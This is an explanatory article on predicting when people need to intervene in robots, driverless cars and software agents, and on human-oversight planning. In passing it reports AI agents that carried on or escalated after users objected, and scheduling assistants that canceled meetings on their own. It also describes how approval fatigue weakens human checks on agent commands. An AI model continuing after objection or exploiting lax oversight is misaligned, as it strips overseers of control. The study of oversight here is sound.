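# Predicting When a Human Will Need to Intervene in an Autonomous System

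## Semi-autonomous systems and how people step in

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that acts alone under some conditions and needs human help under others. A campus delivery robot, for example, can plan a route and drive its package to the right building, but then come to a closed door. The robot may be able to push the door open if it is light, but someone has to come if it is heavy. Before the robot tries, its software has to estimate whether it will need help, because an unnecessary call takes a person away from other work and a missed one leaves the robot stuck.

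Sidewalk delivery robots still cannot open doors or press elevator buttons, according to Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026). Serve Robotics, which runs 2,000 of them in 20 cities, has built a talking prototype that asks pedestrians to press the crosswalk button.

A semi-autonomous system saves nothing if it calls a person too often, but it lets errors through if it calls too rarely. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes this trade-off for software agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had the problem of too many requests in December 2025, when a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than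 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests came close enough together to create a backlog. The delays added to congestion on already jammed streets, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had adopted the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Asking people to step in too often can also let errors through. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most prompts concern safe commands. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session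 and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment, and people might check more carefully when their own files are at stake, but that would not easily explain the decline within a session.

### Four levels of autonomy, four feedback signals

A level of autonomy is a mode of operation that sets what the system may do alone and what the person must do. The usual scheme has four levels. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) devised it in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* for planners that learn from human feedback how much to do alone. In the door example, *no autonomy* means that a person opens the door, by hand or by remote control. Under *verified autonomy*, the robot proposes to open the door and waits for explicit approval. Under *supervised autonomy*, it opens the door while a person watches, ready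 to take over. Under *unsupervised autonomy*, no person takes part.

A level of autonomy applies to a particular action in a particular situation, so one machine can change levels within a minute. In a driving simulation by Basich and colleagues, a car has to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. Before pulling out, it must either get approval to act or hand control to a human. Once in the oncoming lane, it cannot safely stop to wait for an answer, so its only options are supervised driving and full human control.

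The person gives the system one of four feedback signals: approval, disapproval, override, or no response. Approval and disapproval occur only under verified autonomy, while override and no response occur only under supervised autonomy. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens after each signal. If the person approves, the robot tries to open the door, though it may still fail. If the person disapproves, the robot stays where it is and needs another plan. If the person overrides, they take control, and the robot later resumes from the situation they leave it in. If the person does not respond, the robot continues what it was doing.

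A supervisor's inaction is weak evidence that they agree with the robot, because they may have looked away. Unsupervised actions produce no signal, so a system that stops involving people also stops collecting data on what they would have said.

The mix of signals depends on the level of autonomy as well as on the quality of the work. In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required approval for each action, which is verified autonomy, though users could switch the approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation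 is that these users had moved from approving every step to watching and interrupting. This seems more likely than that the agent served its most practiced users worst, which is what a count of overrides alone would suggest.

### Who starts it

An intervention is a person's act that changes or replaces what the system was doing, such as a driver grabbing the wheel. In a help request, the system asks a person to approve, advise or take control, as when a robot asks a passerby to press a button.

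Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, adds that an intervention is temporary. For example, the driver of a self-parking car may pause the maneuver until a group of preschoolers has passed. She may take the wheel for a while to keep the car off the soil around a tree, or tell it to change direction earlier just this once. Each time, the automation then takes over again. Changing the car's software so that it always avoids tree beds would be reconfiguration, which Herrmann thinks is the right remedy if people keep having to step in. In ordinary usage, shutting a system down also counts as an intervention.

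Judging by the Claude Code data, the agent stops itself and people interrupt it for different reasons. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. When the agent stopped itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped because it lacked credentials or access (12%) or to seek approval before acting (11%). People interrupted mostly to supply technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Others interrupted because they already had enough to continue on their own (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). These last two groups matter for prediction because nothing had necessarily gone wrong.

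The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the agent has some ability to recognize when it is uncertain, but acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### From adjustable autonomy to semi-autonomous systems

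Researchers were studying these handovers well before language models could run software. They called the subject adjustable autonomy, meaning that a system varies its own independence by passing a decision to a person or taking it back. Early systems used simple tests to decide when to hand over. Some did so when the expected benefit of asking exceeded that of acting alone, and others when uncertainty was high, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the system lacked the ability to decide.

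A project called Electric Elves, first reported in 2000, showed how such tests fail in an office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how each researcher in a group at the University of Southern California had a software assistant, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. The first version learned from examples when to act and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One assistant then canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its examples. Another canceled the weekly research meeting because the time limit forced a choice. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

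Friday's rules for choosing who should make a decision were often reasonable, but they didn't account for whether that person would answer in time or how waiting would affect everyone else. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence, such as asking the user, delaying the meeting to allow more time, and only then having the agent decide alone. Their planner scores a decision by its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting for it, weighted by the chance of a reply at each moment. They report that this version ran continuously for months and made sensible choices throughout.

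A robot may need to ask strangers for help. CoBot, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University, guided visitors between meetings. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) had CoBot ask for help whenever its probability of success fell below a threshold. CoBot had no arms, so its probability of opening a door was zero and it always asked. When it was driving, the probability depended on how certain its location estimate was.

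But the rule does not cover an empty corridor. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012), CoBot waited at the elevator for a while and, if nobody came, went to fetch someone from an office. Its planner chose the office by estimating who was likely to be in, willing and able to help, and how far they would have to walk. Rosenthal and Veloso had first surveyed 50 people, whose willingness depended on how recently and how often the robot had already asked, and on whether their last trip had been needed. If the elevator had been deserted, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if another helper had turned up in the meantime. These were answers to a web questionnaire about imagined situations, so people interrupted at their desks may respond differently. *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators* (Arlt,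 Reister and colleagues) describes a more recent robot that, unlike CoBot, can operate the elevator itself when conditions allow, and asks for help when they do not.

Much of the field's current vocabulary comes from Zilberstein (2015), *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*. He lists three reasons to involve a person: the person may see the situation better, do things the system cannot, or do the same things more skillfully. He also divides systems by what their planners represent. A Type I system plans as if it were the only actor. For example, a Roomba vacuum cleaner does not plan for its owner to carry it upstairs after it finishes one floor. A Type II system includes human actions in its plans, along with the uncertainty about whether and when they will happen.

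Zilberstein also distinguishes live states from dead ends. A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, perhaps with help, and at a dead end if it cannot. A Mars rover that halts, keeps its battery charged and waits for instructions is in a live state, but it would be at a dead end if its battery went flat and it had no way to recharge. Zilberstein calls a Type II system *strong* if it always keeps itself safe until help comes, assuming that help does eventually come. The live-state test leaves out the effect of waiting on other people. In the Waymo outage, a car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal could still finish its trip, but it was blocking the street for everyone behind it.

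### The vocabulary of planning and prediction

A *state* is the situation as the system represents it, for example that the robot is at the library entrance, the door is closed and the package is on board. If the representation leaves out the door's weight, light and heavy doors are the same state. An *action* is something the system can do in a state, such as push the door or call someone. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Because actions can fail, the cost of following the same policy can vary from one run to the next. Its *expected cost* is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The planners of Basich and colleagues look for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, including the person's effort.

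Suppose, for example, that calling a person to the door takes five minutes in total. Pushing the door takes one minute, and a failed push adds 20 more while someone frees the robot. If the probability of failure is $p$, pushing takes $1 + 20p$ minutes on average. This is less than five minutes when $p$ is below 0.2, so the robot should ask for help when it expects to fail more than one time in five. A threshold like CoBot's makes sense when it is based on this kind of calculation.

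The probability itself often comes from a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories, here "needs a person" and "does not". Most classifiers compute a score or probability and compare it with a cutoff. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 doors:

| | Door required a person | Robot could manage alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asked | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Robot did not ask | 10 | 890 | 900 |
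| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real needs that the classifier catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. When recall is low, the robot makes errors that nobody stops. *Precision* is the share of the classifier's calls that were justified, here 40 of 100, or 40%. When precision is low, the robot interrupts people unnecessarily. Moving the cutoff so that the robot asks more readily raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

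The Anthropic experiment with dangerous commands measured recall. The human testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). Because all 1,053 commands were dangerous, the experiment did not measure precision, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Since August 2026, the automatic classifier has been the default approver in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

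The *base rate* is how often the predicted event occurs, which is 5% in the table. It strongly affects both accuracy and precision. A robot that never asked for help would be correct on 95% of these doors, while the classifier in the table, which is far more useful, is correct on only 93%. If half of all doors required a person and the classifier kept the same rates of catches and false alarms, its precision would rise from 40% to about 93%. Precision measured on a test set full of failures is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where failures are rare.

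*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of a group of doors a 10% chance of failure, about one in ten should stop the robot. Calibration doesn't require telling doors apart, since a model that gave 5% for every door in the table would be perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. But a planner that uses the probabilities to calculate expected delays depends on calibration. Suppose the model puts failure at 10% for a group of doors that in fact stop the robot 30% of the time. The planner calculates that pushing will take three minutes on average, less than the five needed to call someone, so it has the robot push. Pushing actually takes seven minutes on average.

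## What to predict: intervention, need, failure or the value of help

The delivery robot at the door only had to predict whether its push would fail, because anyone who came could open the door and calling them always took five minutes. Helpers are often less dependable, and people also step in when nothing is wrong. Intervention, need, failure and the value of help are then four different things to predict, and a system that predicts one correctly can still be wrong about another.

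In the definitions below, $h$ is all the information available to the system at a given moment: the situation, the history and the action it is about to take.

- *Intervention*: the person will step in. The system estimates $P(I = 1 \mid h)$, where $I$ is 1 if the person steps in and 0 otherwise.
- *Need*: the person ought to step in. The system estimates $P(N = 1 \mid h)$, where $N$ is 1 if an attentive and capable supervisor, applying an agreed standard, would step in.
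- *Failure*: the agent will fail if left alone. The system estimates $p = P(\text{failure} \mid h, \text{agent continues})$.
- *Value of help*: involving the person will improve the outcome by more than it costs. The system estimates $V(h) = Q_{\text{help}}(h) - Q_{\text{alone}}(h) - c$, where each $Q$ is the expected value of the outcome and $c$ is the cost of involving the person. Help is worthwhile when $V(h) > 0$.

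Need is defined relative to an ideal supervisor, while the value of help depends on the actual supervisor, who may be slow, busy or asleep. Need also depends on the standard for when a person must be involved. If a company requires a manager to approve every refund above $500, a correct refund of $600 still needs a manager.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) chose to predict intervention. They recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people worked through web tasks with an agent. Before each step, their model estimates the chance that the user will take over, based on the page, the history and the agent's proposed action.

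### Four cases

| Case | Will the person intervene? | Ought they to? | Will the agent fail alone? | Is help worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nervous driver takes over from a car that would have coped | Yes | No | No | No |
| A distracted driver misses a real danger | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an alert works in time |
| A shopper steps in over an unstated preference | Yes | Yes, by the shopper's standard | Depends on the test of success | Depends on the purchase |
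| An agent is failing in a way the person cannot fix | Perhaps | Only to stop it | Yes | No, if the agent can stop itself |

Official intervention statistics depend partly on how nervous drivers are. California requires companies to report disengagements, the occasions when a self-driving car being tested leaves automated mode. A disengagement is manual when the driver *believes* they must take control immediately to prevent danger. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. A falling count can also accompany real improvement. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, it would be hard to rule out that staff had stopped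 checking.

The distracted driver is the more dangerous case for a system that predicts intervention. A good model would correctly give this driver a low chance of taking over, and a planner that treats a low score as "no help needed" would drive on. People also miss errors made by software agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 failures in people's dealings with agents, and in 152 of them nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, an agent at the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The flaw was in more than 170 released applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. Since the collection contains only failures, it doesn't show how often people miss errors in general.

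A shopper asks an agent to buy toothpaste and stops it when it picks the wrong brand. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues said they often left out such preferences until they saw the agent going against them. An automatic test that checks only whether toothpaste is in the basket would count the agent's choice as a success, so a failure predictor trained on that test would give no warning. Sometimes the preference doesn't exist at the start, and about 5% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified came from users who changed their requirements mid-task. Whether the agent should have asked about the brand is a separate question. Asking may be more trouble for the shopper than getting the wrong toothpaste, though it would probably be less trouble than getting the wrong sofa.

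A perfect failure predictor would trigger requests for help even when help would achieve little. For example, when an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, failure is almost certain and a person can do nothing about it. In other cases, the person knows what to do but cannot regain control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 42 incidents in which someone tried to stop the agent, override it or hand the task to a person, but failed to restore human control. In 25 of these, the agent carried on or escalated after the user had objected.

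### What intervention records leave out

Suppose a car with a safety driver passes through 100 similar junctions. Without intervention, it would make an error at 20 of them. The driver could prevent any of these errors by taking over, so the car needs intervention at the same 20 junctions where it would fail.

| | Driver took over | Driver did not take over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | 18 | 2 (distracted driver) | 20 |
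| Intervention not needed | 12 (nervous driver) | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The company that runs the car cannot fill in this table from its records. They show 30 takeovers, and 2 errors at the other 70 junctions. To split the takeovers into 18 and 12, the company would have to know what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Because of this missing counterfactual, a record of interventions doesn't show which ones were needed.

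The true error rate is 20%, but every simple way of using the records gives a wrong figure. If the company counts each takeover as an error prevented, it gets 32%. If it discards the takeovers and uses only the junctions where the car drove on, it gets 2 in 70, or about 3%. If it counts only the errors that occurred, across all 100 junctions, it gets 2%.

The 3% figure is an example of *selective labels*, where people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) explains that a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how judges' past bail decisions hide the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*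 (2018), a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of an outcome among cases where a person made a particular decision, when the user wanted $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance among all cases. For the car, the model would estimate the chance of an error only at junctions where the driver saw no reason to act.

The 2% figure is misleading for a different reason. The driver prevented an error at 18 junctions, so those junctions look safe in the records. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this an intervention effect, meaning that the decision itself changes the outcome.

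One remedy is to simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* for takeovers during 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of each takeover, then simulated the next few seconds of its driving. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they replaced that path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The simulations produced 29 contacts that the drivers may have prevented, compared with 18 actual contacts in the driving they studied.

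The count of takeovers includes every exit from automated mode, and only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, so it would be wrong to attribute 99.9% of them to nervous drivers. Contact is also a narrow standard, since a driver may be right to take over to prevent a near miss. The simulated outcome also depends on the model of other people's reactions, which in these results gave a single fixed response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues themselves call such simulations informative but not definitive.

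*DRARL* (2025) tries to separate takeovers caused by failures of the driving software from casual takeovers and those with unrelated causes, using 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. To test whether the method recognizes casual takeovers, the researchers treated each of 2,400 frames of normal driving as one. This is a reasonable substitute, but real takeovers probably cluster in situations that look more alarming than normal driving.

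Another option is to trust people where they agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from human decisions when the experts are very confident, and from observed outcomes everywhere else. This helps if the experts are right when they are confident, but if every safety driver fears the same harmless maneuver, the model will learn to treat it as dangerous.

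### When a review pays for itself

The calculation for the robot at the door also applies to reviews in general. Suppose an error loses 100 units of value and a review uses 5. If the reviewer repairs every error, a review is worthwhile when $100p > 5$, where $p$ is the failure probability, so $p$ must exceed 5%. If an error loses $L$ and a review uses $c$, the condition is $p > c/L$.

This is essentially a rule that Chow derived in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the threshold depends on the costs, not the model. A better model estimates $p$ more accurately but doesn't change the threshold.

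Now suppose the reviewer repairs only 60% of failures. Reviewing costs 5, and the 40% of failures that get through cost another $40p$ on average. The condition becomes

$$100p > 5 + 40p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{5}{60} \approx 8.3\%.$$

In general, if the reviewer repairs a share $r$ of failures, a case should be reviewed when $p > c/(rL)$. A less capable reviewer should see fewer cases, because each review prevents less loss on average.

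A 60% repair rate is not an especially pessimistic assumption. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on tasks in six areas, including airline bookings and coding, with varying amounts of human participation. With a human as an equal partner, agents completed at most 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the human a larger role brought diminishing returns and sometimes made results worse. Handovers can also be incomplete. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that 25.9% of coding agents' reports on lasting obstacles gave the person only part of what they needed.

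Reviewers can also spoil work that was going well. Let $d$ be the share of would-be successes that a review turns into failures. A review then saves $rpL$ on average, but costs $c$ plus $d(1-p)L$ in new errors, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{c/L + d}{r + d}.$$

If the reviewer in the example spoils just 2% of good runs, the threshold rises from 8.3% to about 11.3%.

When the review itself carries no penalty, the condition reduces to $p > d/(r+d)$. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this version on language-model agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. When the critic's estimated probability of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one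 as riskier about 94% of the time. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best. With the most favorable settings, they did not affect a second agent's success rate.

ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores through text commands, gave the opposite result. In a pilot of 50 tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed more often than that, and interventions helped in the full test, though only by 2.8 percentage points. The helper was an automatic critic, so these rates are weak evidence about human help. But the pilot shows that a team can estimate $r$ and $d$ from a few dozen tasks before deciding whether to intervene.

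### Calibration Is Not Control

These thresholds assume the same repair rate in every situation. Suppose instead that two situations both have a 50% chance of failure, but the reviewer can repair 90% of failures in one and none in the other. With the costs above, a review gains 40 on average in the first situation and loses 5 in the second, yet any threshold on failure probability would send both to review or neither.

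Work on *learning to defer*, where a classifier may pass a case to an expert, takes this into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, included the expert's mistakes in the training objective, so they could tune the classifier to focus on examples the expert gets wrong. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule is to defer when the helper's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than the penalty set for asking. Researchers can run a classifier and its helper on the same example and compare the results, but an agent in the middle of a task follows only one path, so what would have happened on the other is again unknown.

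Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by using replayable tasks. They stopped an agent partway through an ALFWorld chore, rebuilt the same situation, and ran each available choice from it: continue, hand over to a helper, or quit. The helper was the simulator's built-in planner. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for handing over and for each step. The agents were two fairly small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a controller, the program that makes the choice, on these branches, but during testing it had only the history up to the decision.

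*Regret* is the average gap between the score of a controller's choice and the score of the best choice. A controller that acted on predicted failure had a regret of 0.506, although its failure estimates were reasonably well calibrated. One that learned from the outcomes of all three choices had a regret of 0.110.

Those two controllers differed in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran another comparison in which they changed what the model learned to predict but kept the inputs and learning method the same. They also kept the decision rule the same in all but the last row.

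| What the model learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| The score if the agent continues | 0.451 |
| The score from handing over minus the score from continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether handing over succeeds | 0.124 |
| The score from handing over | 0.094 |
| The scores from handing over and from continuing, separately | 0.069 |

Most of the improvement came from learning about the helper. The difference between the two scores is closest to the value of help as defined above, but it did worse than the handover score alone, probably because the controller could also quit. The controller can use the difference to judge whether handing over is better than continuing, but not whether quitting is better than both.

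Better calibration could not have closed the gap. Among situations with a predicted failure probability above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed along the whole scale. The usual recalibration methods change the scores but keep the situations in the same order, so a freely chosen threshold can still only divide them in the same ways. In one test, recalibration reduced the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

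The researchers then tested the controllers on 300 new tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, as the helper. The controller that acted on predicted failure handed over in 48% of tasks and succeeded in 37%. The controller trained on outcomes handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

The result supports the argument well, but the controller's performance was modest. Its average score was 0.020, while quitting every task after one step would have scored −0.010. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from stopping at the right time. The helper was also always a planner, which, unlike a person, starts work at once and does not get tired or resent a pointless call.

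### When failure probability is good enough

A threshold on failure probability works when the value of help rises steadily with the risk of failure, which Lin and colleagues give as the general condition. This condition holds if the helper repairs the same share of failures everywhere, at the same cost. It also holds if the helper is equally likely to be right on every case, as Jitkrittum and colleagues show for classifiers. It holds even if the helper does worse on harder cases, provided that the extra failures outweigh the drop in the share repaired.

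The clearest example is a helper who always succeeds. Zhang and colleagues simulated one for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by replacing the helper's answers with the correct ones. A wrong answer scored 1.5 points less than a right one, and asking for help deducted 0.1 points, so the best rule is to ask whenever the failure probability exceeds $0.1/1.5$, or about 6.7%. This is the simple cost threshold again, and the controller only has to estimate the probability of failure. The same is true of the robot at the door.

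Failure probability is a poor substitute for the value of help when the helper is a specialist, excellent on some cases and no better than the agent on others. It also misleads when mistakes are irreversible, because the situations with the highest risk include many where failure is already unavoidable or the warning comes too late for the helper to act.

The choice of what to predict can also make little difference. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the actual helper was the same model checking its own answer. Training on the outcomes of help reduced regret by only 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA reduction is within the margin of error. On GSM8K, the helper seems to have been too weak for good timing to matter much.

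The practical argument for predicting failure is that the data are easier to collect. Any unsupervised run shows whether the system fails, whereas learning the value of help requires trying the help. In ALFWorld, running both the continuation and the handover took about twice as long as running the continuation alone. In a related test with four possible actions, doing only a well-chosen quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the benefit. The comparison is harder with people, because a supervisor who has already been asked for help can't respond to the same situation as if for the first time. A company could instead ask for help in a random sample of similar situations and compare the average results with those where it did not ask. That would be acceptable where mistakes do little harm, but not when a car is approaching a pedestrian.

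## Planning with a model of the human supervisor

In the ALFWorld experiments, a controller chose whether to continue, hand over or quit at a single point in a task. A delivery robot's planner, by contrast, can account for a door on the route before the robot sets out. If the supervisor is unlikely to let the robot open the door, a longer route without one may save everyone time. To compare the routes, the planner has to predict what the supervisor will do at the door and how much effort that will take.

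Basich and colleagues designed such a planner in 2020 and called it a *competence-aware system*. It chooses a level of autonomy along with every action and learns from the supervisor's feedback which level to use in each situation. The journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), revises the design, presents new simulations and reports data from a prototype car.

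### Three models

The *domain model* describes the task's states, actions, action costs and goal as if the robot worked alone. Its transition function, $T(s,a,s')$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A robot that never dealt with people could find the lowest-cost route using only this model.

The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and where the system may use each one. The *feedback model* describes the supervisor. Between them they contain five functions:

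| Function | Meaning | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy profile, $\kappa$ | The levels the system may use for an action in a state | The robot may ask for approval or call someone, but may not open the door alone |
| Cost of autonomy, $\mu$ | What a level costs the system | Battery charge spent waiting for an answer |
| Feedback profile, $\lambda$ | The probability of each feedback signal | 70% approval, 30% disapproval |
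| Human cost, $\rho$ | What a level costs the person | The time it takes to walk over |
| Human transition function, $\tau_H$ | Where the person is likely to leave the system after taking control | The robot is on the far side of the door |

The autonomy profile can combine permanent rules with provisional ones. For example, the law may forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone, while the car may need approval to edge past a parked truck only until it has built up a track record. Designers write the starting profile, but they rarely know the feedback profile or the human transition function in advance, so the system estimates both from experience. Each feedback signal, such as an override of a left turn at a busy intersection, is a labeled example. In the journal version, the system learned the feedback profile with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees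 and can predict feedback in situations the system has not yet met.

The planner's state also includes the level of the last action, because a person who has been watching for the past minute may react differently from one who has just looked up. The designer can also add a small penalty for changing levels, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth. Fatigue is harder to represent, because it builds up over many requests and the state holds only the latest level.

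In the total cost that the planner minimizes, the designer sets the weights of task costs, autonomy costs and human costs.

### What happens at each level

In the 2020 version, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ depends on the level of autonomy:

$$
P(s' \mid s, a, \text{level}) =
\begin{cases}
\tau_H(s,a,s') & \text{no autonomy} \\
\lambda(\text{approval})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{disapproval})\,[s'=s] & \text{verified} \\
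\lambda(\text{no response})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau_H(s,a,s') & \text{supervised} \\
T(s,a,s') & \text{unsupervised}
\end{cases}
$$

With no autonomy, the human transition function alone determines the result. Under verified autonomy, the domain model applies if the person approves the action. If the person refuses, the state does not change, which the model represents with the bracket $[s'=s]$, equal to 1 when the state is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Under supervised autonomy, the domain model applies if the person does not respond, and the human transition function applies if the person overrides the system. Under unsupervised autonomy, only the domain model applies.

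The journal version changes two of these lines. An approved action runs under supervision, so a person can approve it and still override it. Overrides are also possible at the unsupervised level, though they should be rare. Both versions treat an override as a clean handover, with no separate outcome for one that comes too late.

Suppose that opening the door costs the robot 1, asking for approval costs 2, and having a person open the door costs 10, also after a refusal. Suppose too that the robot always succeeds once it has approval. If the probability of approval is $p$, asking first costs

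$$2 + p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 10 = 12 - 9p$$

on average. Calling the person at once costs 10, so asking first is cheaper when $p$ exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. The robot should therefore ask in many cases where it expects a refusal, because a question is cheap compared with the work that an approval saves.

If there is also a second route that has no door but adds 5 to the travel cost, going to the door and asking is better only if $12 - 9p < 5$, which means $p$ must exceed 7/9, or about 78%. With $p$ at 50%, a robot already at the door should ask, but a planner that looked ahead would have sent it along the second route. The simulated car in the journal version learned such detours. After 100 trips around a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, it tended to avoid the downtown and university areas, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more human help.

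The equation on its own also allows a less sensible plan, in which the robot keeps asking after each refusal because neither its state nor its estimate of $p$ has changed. If the answers were independent, it would need $1/p$ requests on average and spend $1 + 2/p$ in total. With $p$ at 50%, that is 5, compared with 7.5 for asking once and then calling the person. But someone who has just refused will probably refuse again, and will be more annoyed the second time. The journal version's navigation simulations rule this plan out by requiring the car to choose a different action after a refusal.

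### Competence belongs to the team

The *competence* of the system, for a given action in a given state, is the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost if the system knew the person's true feedback probabilities:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q^*(s,(a,l);\lambda_H)$$

Here $\lambda_H$ is the person's true feedback profile, and $q^*$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ at level $l$ and then following the best plan. *Level-optimality* is the share of states in which the system operates at its competence.

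A hypothetical robot can open a certain door every time, and it may either ask for approval first or call a person immediately, which has a cost of 10. If its supervisor approves 90% of its requests, asking has an expected cost of 3.9, so the robot's competence is verified autonomy. If the supervisor approves 10%, the expected cost of asking rises to 11.1, so its competence is no autonomy, even though the robot is equally skilled in both cases. Basich and colleagues accept this result and state that the system is only as competent as the human believes it to be.

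They define competence this way for two reasons. A supervisor may notice black ice or an obstacle in fog that the sensors miss, and the system can operate within the resulting limit without representing the reason for it. The definition also avoids setting an arbitrary performance score above which a machine counts as competent.

However, it does not protect against a supervisor who overrates the machine. The journal version assumes that the person understands the system well enough to prevent actions it cannot perform. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers who had seen 50 or more prompts let about 95% of the commands through. A planner that learned from those testers would correctly predict that approval was almost certain. It could be perfectly level-optimal and still be dangerous, because level-optimality measures how well the system fits its supervisor's behavior,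 whether or not that behavior is wise.

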